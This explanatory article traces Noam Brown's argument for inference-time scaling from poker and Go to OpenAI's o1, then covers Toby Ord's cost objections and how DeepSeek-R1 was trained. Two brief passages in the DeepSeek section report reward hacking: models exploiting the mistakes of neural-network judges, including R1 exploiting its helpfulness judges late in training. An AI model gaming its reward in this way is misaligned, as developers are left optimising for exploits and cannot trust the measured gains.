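# Noam Brown and the industry-wide turn to inference-time scaling

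## Brown's argument before o1: what poker and Go suggested about language models

Noam Brown is an AI researcher at OpenAI who helped build the first computer programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. He is also one of the people most closely associated with inference-time scaling, the practice of giving a trained language model more computation while it works on an answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed that this could work, and within months DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and others had similar models. Crediting Brown with this industry-wide shift involves three separate claims: that he shaped o1, that o1 changed what other laboratories did, and that his public arguments influenced them independently of o1. Brown's argument for inference-time scaling predates o1 and grew out of work on games.

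A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Test-time compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer a question. A model can use more of it by writing intermediate text before its answer, called a chain of thought, or by attempting the same question many times.

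Brown worked in algorithmic trading and then at the Federal Reserve before starting a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012, where a professor happened to want someone to work on poker. He later joined Meta's research laboratory and co-created Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in ordinary language. He moved to OpenAI in July 2023. In his biography for a Stanford talk that autumn, he listed his research topics at OpenAI as multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models.

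### Poker

When Brown started his doctorate, academic researchers competed mainly by building larger poker programs. Texas hold'em has about 2.5 billion possible hands by the last round, too many to handle one by one, so researchers grouped similar hands into "buckets" and computed a strategy for the buckets. Brown told the podcast No Priors that his group went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 to 90,000, and that each year's larger program beat the previous one.

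In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs*. (The big blind is a compulsory bet used as a unit for measuring wins and losses.) Brown was struck that the professionals stopped to think in difficult spots, sometimes for a minute, while Claudico, which had trained for two months on a thousand processors, acted instantly. He told No Priors that he later calculated that a comparable pause would have helped the program as much as making the model about 100,000 times larger. He had managed a factor of about 100 in three years, and said that everything he had done until then was "just a footnote" by comparison.

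The published evidence is in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), which Brown wrote with his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm. Their method starts from a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game computed in advance. During a hand, the program solves the part of the game it has reached again in finer detail. Brown and Sandholm measured the results by exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower scores are better.

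| Test game | 200 buckets, blueprint only | 200 buckets, best solving during play | Largest blueprint, no solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) |

In the small flop game, then, solving during play helped about as much as making the blueprint 150 times larger. The multiplier is far bigger in turn hold'em, where a blueprint 100 times larger only halved exploitability, while solving during play cut it by a factor of six. If each further hundredfold increase halved exploitability again, the blueprint would have to grow well over 100,000 times to match solving during play. That is the order of magnitude Brown quotes, but it is an extrapolation far beyond the largest blueprint in the experiment, and the multiplier plainly depends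 on the game.

Libratus, Claudico's successor, was built around this kind of solving. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in professional poker. The match is weaker evidence for search than the table is, because Libratus also differed from Claudico in other ways. It took more than 15 million core-hours to build, against 2–3 million for Claudico, and every night it repaired weaknesses its opponents had found that day. Brown's later six-player program, Pluribus, is clearer evidence. It beat professionals even though it searched only a few moves ahead and cost under $150 to train.

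### From poker to language models

Brown did not at first expect language models to get anything similar soon. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, he described a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence, and Brown answered that it was quite far away. Brown thought larger models would keep improving, but that the money would run out before scale alone produced superintelligence. The missing piece was a general way to reason, which looked to him like a big unsolved research problem. Sutskever agreed that something more was needed but thought it might not be so hard. Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose.

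Brown's recollection is the only evidence for this exchange, but in it he admits he was "convinced incorrectly" that the method would take a long time. It also complicates any story in which he brought the idea to OpenAI. By Brown's account, Sutskever had the better guess about how soon such a method could exist, although Brown had stronger evidence that it would be valuable.

Brown was making the case in public by February 2023, when he observed in an Imbue interview, *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), that research on language models was scaling up training while the cost of each answer stayed fixed. He told No Priors that a leading model probably cost $50 million to train and about a penny to query. Training budgets could perhaps grow another hundredfold before they became unrealistic, he said, but hardly anyone had tried to increase spending per query.

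Brown made the argument most fully in a Twitter thread in July 2023, when he joined OpenAI, and he began it with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that proposes moves from a board position and a tree search that plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the program with and without search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. It scored 5,185 with search, at five seconds a move, and 3,055 with the network alone, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

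Brown equated that gap with 100,000 times more pretraining. The ratings were measured, but the conversion is his own and assumes that every tenfold increase in training would add about 430 Elo points. The bare network is also an odd baseline, because it owed its strength to extensive search during training. AlphaGo Zero used search to choose each of its training moves, and the network learned to imitate those choices.

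The thread's measured exchange rate between training and test-time compute came from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards of different sizes and, on the largest, varied how many positions, or nodes, each model could examine before moving. Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times the test-time compute at the same playing strength. At that rate, an agent that needs a 225-node search to reach some rating would need 15 nodes with ten times the training. With a hundred times the training it would need only one node, leaving no search to remove. Conversely, a search 225 times larger could provide the same strength as a hundredfold increase in training.

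Jones had expected test-time compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. His explanation is that training has to improve play in every position that might come up, while search only has to improve play in the current position.

Jones's results in Hex support Brown's claim that search can substitute for training, but they give less support to his figure of 100,000. Jones's largest search had 512 nodes, which by his measured trade-off was equivalent to roughly 200 times more training. For any one trained network, the benefit of a larger search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually flattened. Jones also found that tenfold more training added about 500 Elo points. If that rate held for Go, which is uncertain, AlphaGo Zero's search would be equivalent to about 18,000 times more training. That is about a fifth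 of Brown's figure but still large enough to support his argument.

Brown ended the thread by addressing price. A developer pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question, so heavy search makes little sense for a casual query. He argued that some answers are nonetheless worth a very high cost. In his 2026 slides, he still asked the audience what they would pay in inference for new life-saving drugs or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

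### What language models could already do

Language models in 2023 did have ways to use extra computation. The best known was chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). An ordinary prompt might contain a few example questions with their answers, and Wei and colleagues added the working between each question and its answer. In a standard example, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Roger starts with five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The prompt shows that two cans make six balls, and that five and six make eleven, before it gives the answer. The model then writes out its own working for a new question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM got the top score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ahead of a GPT-3 that had been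 specially trained for the task and had a second model to check its answers.

Brown told No Priors it was "kind of shocking" how well such a simple idea worked. He also saw that it was limited, because the model was reproducing the kind of written human reasoning it had been trained on, and nothing in the procedure improved that reasoning as it went along.

The other technique was majority vote, in which the model attempts the same question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues tried it on Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. On MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, the largest Minerva scored 33.6% with a single attempt and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. They explain the gain by noting that there are many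 ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few to get it right, so correct attempts are more likely to agree on an answer.

That is a large improvement for no extra training, and it soon runs out. Minerva reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy by 64 attempts, and Brown's slides describe the curve as flat before 100. A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) makes the reason precise. Let p₁ be the probability that one attempt gives the right answer and pₖ the probability that it gives a particular wrong one. If p₁ is the larger, the chance that the wrong answer outvotes the right one after N attempts is at most

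e^(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and makes its most common mistake 20% of the time, the chance that the mistake wins a vote is at most about 11% with 64 attempts and below 0.02% with 256. If the two percentages are swapped, the same limits apply to the chance that the right answer wins, so more attempts only make the model more reliably wrong. Voting therefore settles on the answer the model already gives most often, and further computation then doesn't help.

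### How far the analogy reaches

Search in Go did not hit such an early ceiling, largely because AlphaGo Zero's search could rely on exact rules that determined which moves were legal, how each move changed the board, and who had won at the end. A language model halfway through an argument has no list of legal next steps and, for most questions, nothing to score the finished answer. Majority vote was a poor substitute for that score.

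Different games also needed different search methods. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, used a hand-written formula to evaluate positions, but nobody could write such a formula for Go. The method that worked for Go then failed in poker. As Meta AI explained, a good chess move is good however often a player chooses it, but a bluff loses value the more a player bluffs. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin game. One player sees how the coin landed and either sells it or challenges the other to guess. If heads sells for a gain of 50 cents and tails for a loss of 50 cents, the guesser should say heads 25% of the time. If the sale values are reversed, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged. A program that searched only that stage could not determine the right percentage.

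Brown spent years making these methods more general, but their reach stayed limited. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presented ReBeL, which handles both chess-like games and poker, but whose guarantee covers only games between two players with directly opposed interests. Cicero had to cooperate with people as well as beat them, so it needed a model of human behaviour built from about 50,000 recorded games. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that learning from scratch, as AlphaZero did, had not worked well in the video game StarCraft, and that what a model absorbs in pretraining had proved extremely important for language models.

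Brown acknowledged from the start that the methods used in poker and Go were limited. He told Imbue that they were "always relatively domain specific" and that the prize would go to whoever found a truly general one. The games therefore provided an estimate of how much computation at the moment of decision might help, but no algorithm that carried over to language models. The estimate was a good reason to look for a general method and to keep spending on the search when early results were modest. It was also conditional, since extra deliberation helps only a system that is already fairly capable. Brown later illustrated this with the example of a pigeon, which will not get better at chess if it thinks for a thousand years.

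In May 2024, Brown was still making the case through games. The abstract of his University of Washington lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024), covers systems from Deep Blue through AlphaGo to Cicero and ends with "potential future applications" to machine learning more broadly. OpenAI announced o1 less than four months later.

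## OpenAI o1: what it showed and what Brown contributed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early, weaker version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers and learned to do this well through reinforcement learning. This training, which chain-of-thought prompting lacked, taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break a hard step into easier ones and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

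OpenAI kept most of its method secret. It did not explain how it scored the model's attempts, which problems it trained the model on or how large the model was, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. It did publish a set of test scores and two charts.

### The scores and the charts

The main test was AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition with 15 problems that have whole-number answers. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time.

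| Model | Method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one attempt | 12% |
| GPT-4o | majority vote, 64 attempts | 13% |
| o1-preview | one attempt | 45% |
| o1 | one attempt | 74% |
| o1 | majority vote, 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1 | 1,000 attempts, re-ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The announcement gives 12% for GPT-4o in its main text and 9.3% in its appendix. On either figure, taking a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by less than five percentage points, and o1 scored about 60 points higher than that vote with a single attempt. In the last row, a scoring function trained by OpenAI ranked the attempts, so a correct answer could win even if few attempts reached it. The scoring function gave o1 a rough equivalent of the final result in a game of Go.

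A programming contest showed how much such a selection step can matter. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. The system wrote many candidate programs, chose which ones to submit and scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 if it had chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could often write a good enough program in thousands of attempts, but it could not reliably identify it.

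The gains were uneven across subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that OpenAI also gave to experts with PhDs, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5% to 92.8% but the biology score only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Brown offered a general explanation for this kind of pattern in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview given after the launch. Extra thinking helps most when a correct solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, as in a Sudoku puzzle. It does nothing for someone who can't remember the capital of Bhutan. (Brown couldn't.)

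One of the two charts plots o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against test-time compute. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Even so, the test-time chart was the first strong public evidence that a general language model could keep improving with extra thinking, well past the point where majority voting would have levelled off.

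### How o1 came about

Most of what is publicly known about o1's development comes from people who worked on it and spoke after it had succeeded. They agree that the work began before Brown arrived in July 2023. He told the Latent Space podcast that when he joined, he saw internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier in which Sutskever already had a clear vision of what was needed. One of the hosts mentioned a rumour, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that Sutskever's early project was codenamed "GPT-Zero". Brown said the early work had some success but did not produce a reasoning model, and that the later work built on it.

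OpenAI's researchers disagreed about what the work was for. Many expected to run out of good training text before they ran out of computation, and wanted reinforcement learning to get more out of the data they had. Brown, who had come from research on games, saw it as a way to spend far more computation on each answer. He now thinks the methods serve both purposes. OpenAI's announcement has traces of both views, since it calls the training "highly data-efficient" just before it introduces the test-time result.

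Brown told Sequoia Capital that he and several colleagues tried different ideas after he joined OpenAI. Among other things, they wanted a model to backtrack, meaning to notice that it has gone wrong and return to an earlier point. There was reason to doubt that a language model would ever do this, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before. Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI on mathematics, had expected never to see it. The team discussed at length how to build the ability in. Eventually they decided to at least try having the model think for longer, as a baseline, and it began to backtrack and correct itself without anyone having designed it to.

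Lightman, who worked on mathematics, remembers the same moment. His group had built several specialised systems for solving problems, and a model trained with the new method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", outscored all of them. He was convinced when he read its chains of thought, in which it would stop, flag a problem and look for another approach. Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, said the approach had not been obvious to her for a long time either.

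Brown says he found the evidence "very conclusive" in October or November 2023. The debate then turned to resources. OpenAI was smaller at the time and short of computing power, most of which was going into scaling up pretraining, so a large investment in reasoning meant taking resources from other work. Brown told Latent Space that colleagues argued over whether the result was a big deal and whether it would generalise, and that the decision to invest made some people unhappy. One researcher, who left for a competitor before the launch, later told him that the project had seemed overrated at the time. Brown credits OpenAI with recognising the early results and investing heavily in them.

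### Brown's share of the credit

The best evidence for Brown's influence comes from Lightman, who told Sequoia Capital that Brown was understating his own conviction and that all of their early one-on-one meetings had been about the power of test-time compute. Lightman said that at several points in the project, Brown asked why they didn't let the model think for longer. They would try it, the model would improve, and Brown would look at them "kind of funny" because they hadn't done it already.

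This recollection comes from a colleague speaking warmly on a podcast with Brown beside him, which is a reason for some caution. But it is specific, it fits what Brown had been arguing in public since early 2023, and it comes from someone who could obviously claim credit himself. It also describes a fairly narrow contribution. Brown kept pressing his colleagues to increase one variable, which is different from inventing the training method that made increasing it worthwhile.

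The dates also suggest that Brown joined a project already under way. Only three or four months passed between his arrival and the evidence he calls conclusive, which is enough time to redirect a project but very little to start one. He doesn't claim to have started it. Sutskever had laid the groundwork, and Lightman's group had years of experience in getting models to do mathematics. OpenAI's launch video and the system card, the safety document published with the model, credit Brown jointly with his colleagues. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, introduced him as "one of the foundational contributors" to o1, which is about right. A list of contributors can show that he was central to the work, but not how much of it would have happened without him.

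OpenAI would probably have built a reasoning model anyway, but Brown may have led his colleagues to see longer thinking as something to scale deliberately sooner than they otherwise would have, when many of them were mainly interested in data. If so, he had some influence on both the model and the test-time chart.

In September 2024, Brown wanted people to pay more attention to the trend in that chart than to the model. He told Sequoia Capital that the release was "more about where it's headed". OpenAI had debated internally whether a system that wasn't better at everything would disappoint people, and even whether o1-preview was worth releasing.

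### Ord's objection

The two lines in OpenAI's charts have different slopes, which matters for any forecast based on them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using a later version of the charts with numbered axes. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra test-time compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute.

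Data from o1's successor, o3, are consistent with this. OpenAI's training curve for the two models rises from about 26% to 88% on a version of AIME as the amount of reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold. Ord also compared the models directly and found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, could match o1's performance using about a third of the tokens, as a slope of one half predicts.

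Ord's concern is cost, since developers pay for test-time compute again with every question. Early reinforcement learning used so little compute that scaling it up added little to the cost of training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains from scaling reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that most further progress would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

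He also estimated that reinforcement learning would need to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. This figure is less reliable because it assumes that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Ord cites Jones's Hex experiments and an estimate from the research group Epoch AI for this. But Jones found that a tenfold increase in training was worth a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute, which makes a hundredfold increase worth 225-fold. Doubling the orders of magnitude from there gives about 50,000, which is still very large but a twentieth of Ord's figure.

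Readers of the online version, *How well does RL scale*, raised two main objections. One was that the slopes don't capture the purpose of reinforcement learning. Any given model stops improving at some point, however long it thinks, and reinforcement learning raises that ceiling. The commenter asked whether Ord believed that Grok 4 before its reinforcement learning could match the finished model if given a hundred times more test-time compute. OpenAI's own figures suggest that it couldn't, since 64 times the computation barely helped GPT-4o on AIME. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking useful, and said most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that developers then have to pay for the longer thinking as well.

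The other objection, which Ord worked out with a commenter named Jacob, offers a reason for the shallow slope. Chains of thought get longer during reinforcement learning, so each training step costs more than the last. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of steps completed, n. Total compute C then grows with n², and

log n = ½ log C.

If accuracy rises steadily with log n, it rises half as fast with log C, because a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Ord thought this might account for much of the effect, though he hadn't checked it fully and it rests on some large assumptions. If so, developers could partly fix the problem by limiting the length of the chains.

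The remaining question is price, which Brown had raised in 2023. A commenter expected customers to pay more as models took on longer and more valuable tasks. Ord replied that many consumers pay about a dollar a day and few would go much above ten, though some industrial uses might support far higher prices. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending per task can rise. Models may be doing jobs that would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second makes AI less economical. The slopes in the o1 charts cannot separate the two, so Ord's measurement is more convincing than the slowdown he infers from it. He said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027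 onwards, so progress in 2026 is not much of a test of his prediction.

### From seconds to days

Thinking times have grown much longer since o1, which typically thought for seconds and sometimes for a few minutes. By mid-2025, Brown was using o3 for small research tasks that took it about three minutes, including web searches. The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad thought for hours.

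However, nobody extended thinking time from seconds to hours just by leaving o1 running. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between scaling within the amount of computation a model used per task in training and scaling beyond it. If a model's chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, the first kind of scaling would improve its performance only up to 100,000 tokens. With the second, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", its performance would keep improving at a million tokens or more.

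Since a few unusually long training tasks would blur the boundary, Tillman sets it at the level below which 99% of training compute was spent. He then proposes measuring how far past the boundary performance continues to rise, and how steep that rise is compared with before. Tillman puts o1 in the first group and thinks that laboratories began to master the second kind only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. This is hard to check because outsiders rarely know how long a model's training tasks were. If he is right, the line in OpenAI's test-time chart would soon have flattened for o1 itself. Extending it took new models trained to think for longer, and the trend Brown pointed to in 2024 was partly a prediction that laboratories would keep training them.

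Longer thinking also slows research. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that if a model needs three weeks to answer, researchers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before they can plan the next experiment. He called this perhaps the best argument for expecting slow progress in AI. One way to shorten the wait is to divide the work among many copies of a model, or agents, that run at the same time.

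In September 2026, OpenAI used this approach to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). The system used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens per agent. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years.

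Brown told Patel that using many agents is a very effective way to scale test-time compute if done well. It is less efficient than one long chain of thought, because no single agent has all the context. He also said there is not yet good science on how it scales to this size. The disadvantage may shrink on very long tasks. Ord has pointed out that a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol can hold only a million tokens in context, after which it has to continue from a summary of its work. Agents that exchange summaries lose information in much the same way, so beyond that length a group of them might be competitive with one long chain.

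## DeepSeek-R1: an open reproduction, and what Brown said about it

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it was trained. R1 is therefore the best public evidence of how much a competitor needed from OpenAI to match o1. Its release also drew Brown into a public argument about whether computing power still mattered.

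### What competitors could see of o1

Competitors knew from OpenAI's launch post that o1 came from reinforcement learning and kept improving with more compute, but apart from a few samples, they couldn't see its chains of thought. The host of the Sequoia Capital interview credited OpenAI for admitting it hid them partly for competitive reasons, and asked Brown whether the decision to hide them had been contentious. Brown didn't think so. He compared it to withholding the weights of a leading model, the learned numbers someone would need to run a copy.

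R1 later showed how much other models can learn from a chain of thought. DeepSeek trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, and turned them into reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results for the Qwen versions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to o1's 74%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, more than twice GPT-4o's score. If OpenAI had shown o1's chains of thought in full, its competitors could have trained their own models on them in the same way.

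### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper that Nature published in September, describes the training. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. Developers would normally show such a model worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The team skipped this step because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out checking and second thoughts, would limit what the model could discover.

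Each training step then went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. It wrote 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning first and the final answer after it.
2. Software checked the attempts, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running a program against a set of tests. A correct attempt earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
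3. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compared each attempt's reward with those of the other 15 attempts at the same question.
4. The training update made the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable because nobody has to judge the answer. The team did not use a neural network as the judge for these questions because it had found that a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes during large-scale training. The reward did not depend on the quality or length of the reasoning.

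The comparison in step 3 is a simple formula. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the right format, so they differ only in correctness. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a false start that the model later corrects gets the same credit as the correction.

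A correct attempt scores higher when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it scores +3.87 and the others score −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The model's ability before training is therefore very important, because it can learn only from questions it sometimes gets right. If it answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, it has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a thousand tries, that chance is less than 2%.

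This may explain why such a simple method hadn't worked well earlier. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a researcher who had been trying verifiable rewards on language models since GPT-1 and GPT-2, thought the reinforcement learning had stayed much the same while the base models had improved. It also fits Brown's view that extra thinking helps only already fairly capable systems.

PPO, the standard alternative to GRPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. AlphaGo Zero's network did something similar for positions in Go. Guo and colleagues explain in their supplement that this is harder for a chain of thought because the model may later reverse what it has written. PPO also usually penalises each token for departing from an earlier version of the model. These penalties add up over a long answer, which can discourage the model from thinking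 for longer. In a test on a smaller DeepSeek model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO needed less computation and was easier to use, but it probably wasn't essential.

### What the training produced

R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the Nature version, and a majority vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. o1 scored 74% with a single attempt and 83% with a majority vote among 64.

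The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over its steps. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Lightman had seen the same kind of backtracking at OpenAI. Nobody designed this behavior in either case, although DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, which gave it examples to draw on.

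Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in response length entirely to the model's own adaptation, but the training settings in their revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), complicate this. The team limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit for the remaining 2,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model learned to use more tokens without any reward for doing so, but within limits the researchers set.

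The jump is useful evidence for Brown's argument. Length and accuracy rose together over the training run, but the model was improving in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The sudden gain when the limit doubled is much closer to an experiment, and it suggests that the lower limit had been holding the model back.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model had been trained on little besides problems with checkable answers. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows scores after each stage, with R1-Zero's for comparison. GPQA Diamond is the set of science questions on which OpenAI had tested o1, Codeforces is a programming contest site, and AlpacaEval uses general requests to measure how often a judge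 prefers the model's responses.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| 1. A few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| 3. Training on selected outputs and general text | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
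| 4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model's output easier to read but its performance slightly worse. In the third, the team had the model generate many answers, kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples. The fourth stage used neural networks to judge helpfulness and safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says they were added this late because the model's reasoning first had to be firmly established. Even then, DeepSeek used the networks that judged helpfulness only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them.

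R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on GPQA, but it was better at programming and far better at ordinary requests. So reinforcement learning alone could produce most of the mathematical ability, and the extra stages mainly made the model usable as a product. In the first stage, a few thousand chains of thought were enough to raise the base model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%, which again shows why OpenAI might want to hide its own models' chains of thought.

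DeepSeek claimed in the abstract of its January preprint that R1 performed comparably to the December 2024 version of o1 on reasoning tasks. An outside test by ARC Prize, which runs a competition built around unfamiliar puzzles, supported this. R1-Zero, R1 and o1 on a low compute setting all scored around 15–20%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

### Whether R1 was derived from o1

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of use by distilling its models. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said that a startup he backed had found R1 making the same mistakes as o1.

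DeepSeek says in the Nature paper's supplement that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. It says it did not add this material on purpose. Shared mistakes could have come from this text, so Khosla's report doesn't settle much. The researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

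Outsiders can't fully check this, because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature's news team that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper for Nature. He couldn't be completely sure either, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, which is a reason not to rely on DeepSeek's word alone.

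Imitating GPT-4o could hardly have produced a score of 78% on AIME, because GPT-4o itself got about 12%, slightly less than DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. To reach 78% by copying, DeepSeek would have needed o1's reasoning, most of which OpenAI had hidden. Text from OpenAI's models may have given R1-Zero a better start, but its score rose from 15.6% to 78% during training that rewarded correct answers.

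Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said much the same about the method. He congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and wrote that its paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is good evidence of independent discovery, since he knew how o1 worked and his employer was accusing DeepSeek of copying. It doesn't contradict the accusation, though, because a laboratory can develop its own training method and still train on someone else's data.

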